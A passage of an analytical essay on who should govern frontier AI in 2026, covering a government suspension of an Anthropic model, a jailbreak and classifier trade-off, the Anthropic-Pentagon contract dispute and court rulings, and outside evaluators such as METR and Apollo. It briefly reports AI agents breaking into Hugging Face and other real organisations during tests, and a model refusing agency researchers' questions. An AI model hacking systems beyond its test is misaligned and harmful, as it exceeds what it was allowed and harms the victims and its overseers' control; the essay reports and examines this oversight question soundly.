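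On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter, clearing Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

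That trade-off is a case of Rudner's inductive risk. Suppose programmers send a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The old classifier stops 95 of them and blocks 10,000 harmless requests, while the new one stops 99 and blocks 20,000. Measuring those numbers gives an engineer no special knowledge of whether stopping four more dangerous requests is worth blocking 10,000 more harmless ones.

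Anthropic admitted that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker must do, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. But it would probably score high on the third, since it needed only a simple request, so its total would depend on how the criteria are weighted. Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell models or access to them.

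### GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, several outlets reported that the White House had told OpenAI to delay its imminent release of GPT-5.6. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would at first be "approving access customer by customer". Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The decision reportedly came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. By contrast, the Commerce Department had sent the Fable letter, and the executive order had given the technical judgement to the NSA.

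The public announcement was milder. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer as saying on 26 June that it was starting with a small group of partners "at the government's request" and had shared their names with the government. Although a company can refuse a request, OpenAI would have taken a risk by doing so, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best product in an afternoon. Hashim concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, but no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. He still thought it was good that the government was acting at all.

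### A secret framework and a public accord

The White House finished the voluntary framework on 3 August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for its release. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large companies had seen it, but most developers who give their models away had not.

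At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord. The version Trump posted, quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), commits the companies to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking into others "in unintended ways". On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his new term for AI and led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). It will also recommend how the government could respond better to incidents under its existing powers, so the Force does not fill the gap in the law that the Fable order exposed.

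Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company is supposed to have minimum internal standards in place, and an independent committee of its board is supposed to have met to review its compliance.

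### Danger as a sales pitch

The suspicion that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity has grown into a broader accusation that developers exaggerate the danger of AI to get rules that protect them from competition. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude in a spying campaign. When a senator called for regulation in response, Yann LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. LeCun feared rules that would drive out open models, which anyone can download and change. At the time he worked for Meta, which had released several.

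Rules can favor large companies over small ones. If complying with a testing law costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40%. The secret framework is a better example than most, because large companies could prepare for tests that smaller ones could not read about. Talk of danger may also help sales directly. Hashim's newsletter quotes the economist Robert Shiller saying that attention to how "dangerously powerful" a model is may help to sell it, and cites a Financial Times finding that Anthropic used language about risk eight times as much as OpenAI in 2026.

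Amodei has replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company supported a California law whose main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. He also says that people can already check some of the claims. That last argument is strong for Mythos, since a flaw that a browser's maker has to fix is hard to dismiss as advertising, but it would have been weak for GPT-2. Frightening people also seems a risky way to sell software, since the Fable order cost Anthropic 18 days of sales of its best public model.

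LeCun could be right about Anthropic's motives even if the danger is real. If Mythos can do what Anthropic says, the company benefits from saying so, but everyone else still has reason to want to know. The danger doesn't mean that Anthropic should choose who gets the model. If anything, it gives people outside the company a stronger claim to be involved in that decision.

### The developers' claim

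Developers have a good track record of finding out what a model can do in tests they have designed, but a worse one of knowing what their models are doing elsewhere. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI realised four days later that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of the month, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some of which took place in April.

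Much of the case for leaving release to developers is that they can see what outsiders can't. But in July the victim knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been the only ones in a position to notice sooner. These incidents don't show that anyone else understood the models better. Both companies did at least investigate and publish what they found, which makes it easier for others to judge how far to rely on them next time.

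Outsiders can easily identify the people who build frontier models, but comparable experts who don't work for a developer are becoming harder to find. Celia Ford, writing in Hashim's newsletter, describes a series of economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies, where an entry-level research economist can earn nearly three times an ordinary professor's salary. Each move adds to the conflicts of interest that already make Anderson's advice hard to follow in AI, although those who move may well keep saying what they think, and some people inside the companies do criticise their employers.

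By Raz's service test, someone who knows nothing about hacking would do well to believe OpenAI when it says that Astra is dangerous, so the rating is good advice. But in deciding to sell Astra anyway, OpenAI also weighed the benefit to its customers against the risk to people who use browsers, and adopting the company's view of that trade-off brings her no closer to her own. If she disagrees, she can stop paying for ChatGPT, but she would still be exposed to people who use Astra to attack her browser.

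So developers do worst on the tests that concern everyone else's right to a say. In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies and a few people were making such decisions. Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one," Amodei replied, and he gave this as one reason he had always supported regulation. His answer was honest, and he has no obvious better one. Anyone whose position comes from having founded a company would find it difficult to answer Estlund's question, "why them and not me?"

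### The government's claim

The government can answer that question much more easily, because voters chose the president and can choose another. But winning an election does not give a president every power, and the Fable letter needed a basis in law. Congress had given the Commerce Department authority over exports, but letting a Canadian use a chatbot may not count as an export. Trump had also stated in his own order that it created no licensing requirement. On this view, the people who suspended Fable 5 used a mandate they had been given for another purpose.

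The government's expertise is hard to judge because outsiders could not see whose expertise it had used. The NSA employs some of the best hackers in the world, and Commerce's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has worked with developers for nearly two years. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If they thought the old safeguards were that good, either Commerce did not ask them before it sent the letter, or it asked and gave more weight to something else. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required.

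The suspension did badly by the government's own standard of national security. It cut off any attackers who had been using Fable 5, but it also cut off companies that were using Mythos 5 to defend their networks. According to Hashim's newsletter, the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos too. The order may have prevented an attack that nobody will hear about, but the government can't expect much credit for that possibility because it hasn't explained what it feared.

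Government officials have interests to declare, as developers do. Hashim's newsletter reports that Trump had regarded Anthropic as a threat to national security until he met Amodei at the G7 summit and found him "nice" and "smart". It also reports that the administration had found Amodei hard to talk to, and that Tom Brown, a co-founder, replaced him in White House meetings. One could reasonably suspect that Anthropic's treatment depended on personal relationships, although the delay to GPT-5.6 is evidence against this, because OpenAI was on better terms with the White House and also had to wait. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

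People could at least challenge the government's decision in ways they could not challenge OpenAI's. Six days after the Fable letter, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department which laws it had relied on and whether it had followed the notice procedure in one of them (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion, a small legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence. But the Fable letter had been confidential, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Nobody outside the government and the large developers could challenge the August framework in detail without knowing what was in it.

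The government has a fair case for keeping some of the framework secret. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which systems the government worries about. But the government could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review, who conducts it, how long it can last and how a company can appeal, without revealing the questions. Paul Tucker's first condition for giving power to an unelected body, a goal clear enough for legislators to check, requires about that much disclosure.

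On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It has also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work beside the evaluators and a large amount of computing power for their tests. These would help the government learn what it needs to know, but they would also make it depend on the company it is supposed to be judging. The deadlines that the White House announced in December all apply to the companies, and none is for publishing the standard.

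## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets limits on military use

Before the order against Fable 5, which was about who could use a model, Anthropic and the American military disagreed about what the military could do with a model it was already using. That dispute began in autumn 2025. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses, while the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to be free to use the model for anything lawful.

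### From contract to ban

Judge Rita Lin heard one of the two resulting lawsuits, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI would select and attack people without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

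That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

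Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

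### Two limits with different reasons

Amodei's main reason for excluding autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. In an email on 15 January, he told Michael that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and deferred to the department's expertise in military operations. Anthropic is well placed to make this technical claim because it trained Claude and has seen it fail.

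Little public evidence supports Anthropic's claim. Anthropic cited its own training and testing, but Lin's order gives no error rates and describes no test of Claude controlling a weapon. Nobody disputed the general point that language models sometimes depart from what their makers intended, and that this is more dangerous when they act unsupervised. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often Claude would attack the wrong person.

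Testers could measure Claude's error rate by putting it through simulated attacks, and later through exercises on a firing range. The tests would include people trying to surrender, civilians carrying tools that look like rifles, decoys and jammed sensors, and human crews would face the same scenes for comparison. This would take a great many trials. If Claude made no mistakes in 300, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence), and lowering that upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake. An enemy would also look for situations the testers had not thought of, so good results might not carry over to a war. The department already tests each new Claude model on tasks like those it has in mind before approving it, so it would not have to rely on Anthropic's account of the results.

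Even good trials would leave a decision that engineers have no special competence to make. Suppose they showed that Claude picked the wrong target in one strike out of 500, and human crews in one out of 400. Claude would be more accurate, but if it allowed the military to carry out ten times as many strikes, it would hit eight times as many wrong targets as the crews.

The reasons for excluding mass surveillance were mostly moral and legal. Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible in ways that existing law did not anticipate, and part of this argument is technical. If an analyst needed five minutes to go through one person's location records, a million people's records would keep about forty analysts busy for a year. A language model could do it much faster, removing a practical obstacle that used to protect people. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans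 than its user intended, which testers could check. But Anthropic's engineers have no special knowledge of whether it is morally wrong, or illegal, for a government to watch its citizens like this.

A more reliable Claude would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons, but it would also make mass surveillance easier, which if anything strengthens the objection to surveillance.

In public, both sides treated the two limits as one. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". In his statement of 26 February, he said that AI can sometimes undermine democratic values, and that some uses are beyond what current technology can do safely. He then rejected the whole demand, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept it. A reader could easily have concluded that AI experts had found both uses unsafe. The essay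 also leaves unclear whether Anthropic would have accepted autonomous weapons if Claude had passed every test. Hegseth made the opposite mistake when he dismissed the company's position as "the ideological whims of Big Tech", because a warning about errors can be right or wrong whatever the politics of the person who gives it.

### The Pentagon's case

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a supplier has no mandate to decide whom a country fights, with what weapons and at what risk. In a democracy, voters choose the people who make those decisions, legislators write the laws that bind them, and courts can enforce those laws. This argument holds even if Anthropic is right about everything. Amodei accepted the principle, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

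Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael's account of the negotiations gives the charge some support. He told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, an officer facing an incoming attack might have had to wait for Anthropic's approval.

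The argument gets stronger if other suppliers follow Anthropic's example. An air-defence system may contain software from dozens of companies. If one banned the use of its software in a certain country, another banned strikes on power stations, and a third rewrote its terms after a change of owner, commanders could hardly plan an operation. People who like Anthropic's limits might dislike those of a company that refused to let its software help defend Taiwan.

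In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) sets out the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that the military depends on keeping control over lawful uses. In *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, Foretek (2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank also cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose. As with Mythos, such dangers would strengthen the case for giving outsiders a say.

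### Why Anthropic could still refuse

Anthropic could accept nearly all of this and still decline to sell. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The military therefore kept its power to decide, though it lost Anthropic's help.

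This reply is weaker when there are fewer alternatives. If ten companies can supply a good enough model, one company's refusal matters little, but a company with no rivals could decide the matter by refusing. Anthropic was not always easy to replace, since the government soon sought access to Mythos despite the ban.

A maker's warning about its product also deserves weight. An aircraft manufacturer can say that a wing will break above a certain load without trying to command the air force, and a general who ignored the warning without doing his own tests would be reckless. Anthropic's warning was also expensive, since the company estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Michael suspected the company of using the negotiations for publicity, which is possible, but the publicity would have been very expensive. The other suppliers' silence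 is weaker evidence that the technology is ready, because they stood to win the contracts.

"All lawful uses" protects people from surveillance only as well as the law does, and the law has gaps. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records collected by phone apps, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. An agency could therefore follow the law as it interprets it and still assemble a detailed record of where Americans go. In a democracy, closing such a gap is Congress's job. Anthropic can argue for a new law and refuse to help in the meantime, but it has no authority to decide for the department what the law should be.

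### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the two laws must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the appeals judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts from managing how the military gets AI during a war.

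Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on most points. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no notice or chance to reply. She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond the law he used, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. Lin did not think a company became an adversary by arguing openly over a contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the claim that Trump's order had exceeded his constitutional powers.

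The department's technical case was weak. Michael had written a four-page memo claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government offered no evidence against this and dropped the claim. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked. The department's rules also called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

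The department then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. It said the court should defer to it because predicting such risks was within its "special expertise". Here expertise is again used to justify authority, this time by the government. Lin answered that even the greatest deference required some reason to suspect sabotage, and that the department had none. Huamani reports that government lawyers also called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. That is hard to reconcile with the department's wish to use them for any lawful purpose, including in weapons. The lawyers could reply that enough trials will reveal ordinary unreliability, whereas a saboteur would hide the fault.

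Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reports that Michael maintained after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He was right about the second designation, which was not part of the case Lin decided. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA, passed in 2018, covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could hamper military operations even if the company meant no harm. It treated the department's failure to give proper notice as a harmless error.

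Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had given little weight to a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked with the CDC on a fix. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

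The courts can both be right about the two laws, since the definitions differ. Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded from much the same record that the government was responding to a refused contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that Hegseth announced his decision before finding reasons for it. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, because it had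 reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction protects Anthropic from the first designation, but the second still lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, or whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal or right. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, but that leaves open what limits a supplier should ask for. The D.C. Circuit came closer to saying who should decide. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports the court's view that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, though the ruling was about what the department may exclude from its supply chain.

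### Refusing and ruling

A right to refuse takes much less to justify than a right to rule, because it covers only what a person or company does itself and doesn't put other people under a duty. A pacifist engineer can turn down a job at a missile factory without being an expert on war, or even being right about it. Anthropic's lack of special knowledge about surveillance therefore doesn't count against its refusal to help with it. That lack would count heavily if Anthropic had said that the military must give up mass surveillance altogether because people who understand AI oppose it.

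Contract terms are less clear-cut than a plain refusal, because they restrict what the buyer does after the sale. But the department could reject them and go elsewhere, as it did. The phone call that Michael described comes closer to ruling. Once the military relied on Claude, an executive could have decided in the middle of an operation whether it went ahead as planned. The two sides could have avoided this by writing down the exceptions in advance, or by agreeing on how long Anthropic would keep supplying the model after a disagreement.

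The government also had a right to refuse, which it could have exercised by ending the contract and buying from someone else. It went much further when it ordered contractors to shun Anthropic entirely and threatened to make the company supply Claude without limits. A company's right to refuse is not absolute, because governments can sometimes justify compulsion in an emergency. But the authority to compel would come from a law that Congress passed, not from the military's knowledge of war.

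Anthropic does fairly well on Raz's service test as an adviser on reliability, because a commander who knows little about language models would probably make fewer mistakes by heeding its warning. The commander should still want trials, since nobody has yet checked Anthropic's judgement about weapons against results. Anthropic does badly on the scope test for surveillance. The department has more experience of war, but its mistake about Claude shows that it needed Anthropic's knowledge too. It also left the risk assessment to the official who was trying to win the negotiation, which is the kind of conflict the interest test is meant to identify.

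The ruling of 25 September could make such advice harder to get. The former officials warned that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". A developer that has found a serious weakness in its model might prefer to sign the contract without mentioning the weakness.

Anthropic's refusal also restricted only Claude and did not stop the department from using another company's model for surveillance or weapons. A law could cover every model, for example by requiring a warrant for location data that agencies buy, or by setting a standard that any autonomous weapon must meet in independent trials. Voters who disliked the law could try to change it.

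## Outside evaluators, auditors and scientific panels

In the summer and autumn of 2026, some of the people who build frontier models asked governments and competitors to help them slow down. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

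The letter makes the weakest of the three kinds of claim. Its signatories think their work gives them something worth hearing, but they leave the decision to governments. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter is stronger because its signatories come from rival companies. But OpenAI's employees risked little by signing, because OpenAI itself said the world might one day need to pace AI, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

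In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He also proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. He can give orders only at Anthropic, and he did not claim that his expertise entitles him to give them anywhere else. A sceptic could ask why Anthropic did not slow down first. Amodei could reply with the argument for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause, that stopping alone achieves little.

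In November the non-profit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR was gathering its evidence when Amodei's essay appeared, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made that estimate without the company's internal data. Outsiders will also need internal data to check any promise to slow down, which is much of the reason for giving them access.

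### What evaluators do

An outside evaluator either runs its own tests on a model or checks the developer's argument that the model is safe. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done both. It published its first results, on GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. For years, evaluators usually tested a model for a short period around its release. Before releasing GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI gave METR (2026) remote access to the finished model, a version with its safeguards removed, and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire.

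This kind of testing can show what a finished model can do, but it shows much less about what happens inside the company, where developers train models and use them for months before anyone else sees them. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Afterward, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

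Anthropic went first. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk teams have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which differ a good deal:

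| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, speaking to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, a narrower subject than METR had proposed |
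| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | About six weeks, with no publication of results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful, but it is hard to call them employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who may discuss work only with approved colleagues. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

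Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator could therefore do everything in its agreement well and still not know whether the company had skipped a required test before release.

### Who chooses and who pays

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose its evaluators, set different terms for each, and in many cases approves the individual researchers. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection doesn't depend on the magazine's motives. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

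METR meets the financial part of that standard fairly well. Donors fund it, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Goodfire is a harder case because it is a company, and Mowshowitz thinks its project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

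An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' reports can depend on who chooses, pays and checks them. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe leaving about half of 473 factories under this system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

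No AI developer has anything like the Gujarat system. METR doesn't depend on fees, so it has less reason than the Indian auditors to please the developers it evaluates, but it can't do its most important work unless they invite it. It also advises developers on writing their safety policies, which could make it reluctant to find that a policy was badly designed.

METR's record so far is reassuring on this point. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and pointed out that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, sixteen experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when they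 had taken 19% longer. Anthropic responded to the criticism by letting METR see more, which is to the credit of both. But it could have let METR see less, and a company with something to hide probably would.

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't rely on developers for payment. The government set it up in 2023 and gave it no power to keep a model off the market. It tests models before release because developers agree to let it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes among the testers of its models and said outside testers of o3 had received early versions as well as the final candidate. A public institute is easier to defend to someone who distrusts the industry than an evaluator the industry has picked, but it still needs the industry's cooperation.

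### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators have slowly won more freedom to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 in June. The four developers covered in a May report had no say over METR's conclusions but could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers published. Anthropic then agreed that it could not veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute these publicly. Other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

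The first big test of such terms came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster, worsening the risks METR worries about.

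His second reason is a good one if it is true, but readers can't check whether it is. Commercial and safety concerns are both reasons to hide the same facts, so even McCandlish might find it hard to say which one led to hiding them.

METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but most people who read it would have imagined a smaller number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed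 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI are stricter in one respect. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means, such as from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

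Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired found the terms unacceptable. According to Mowshowitz, they had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's ostensible reason for firing them was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. They argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. The three may be bitter about losing their jobs, but they also know where such information is kept. Whatever the truth about the firings, an engineer who has heard about them may hesitate to talk to Apollo.

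On the contestability test, these arrangements let a few people outside the company see its reasons and tell everyone else roughly how worried to be. Nobody can check the evaluators without similar access. A second evaluator who read the same evidence without knowing METR's conclusion would provide a valuable check.

No outside evaluator can stop the release of an AI model. In June, OpenAI proposed that the federal government be required to evaluate the most capable models before release but not decide whether companies could release them, according to CSO Online (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may bring in outside assessors whenever, and in whatever depth, is most likely to be informative. Under either arrangement, an evaluator that thought a model was dangerous could publish a warning and hope that customers, journalists or the government would act on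 it.

### Whether evaluators know enough

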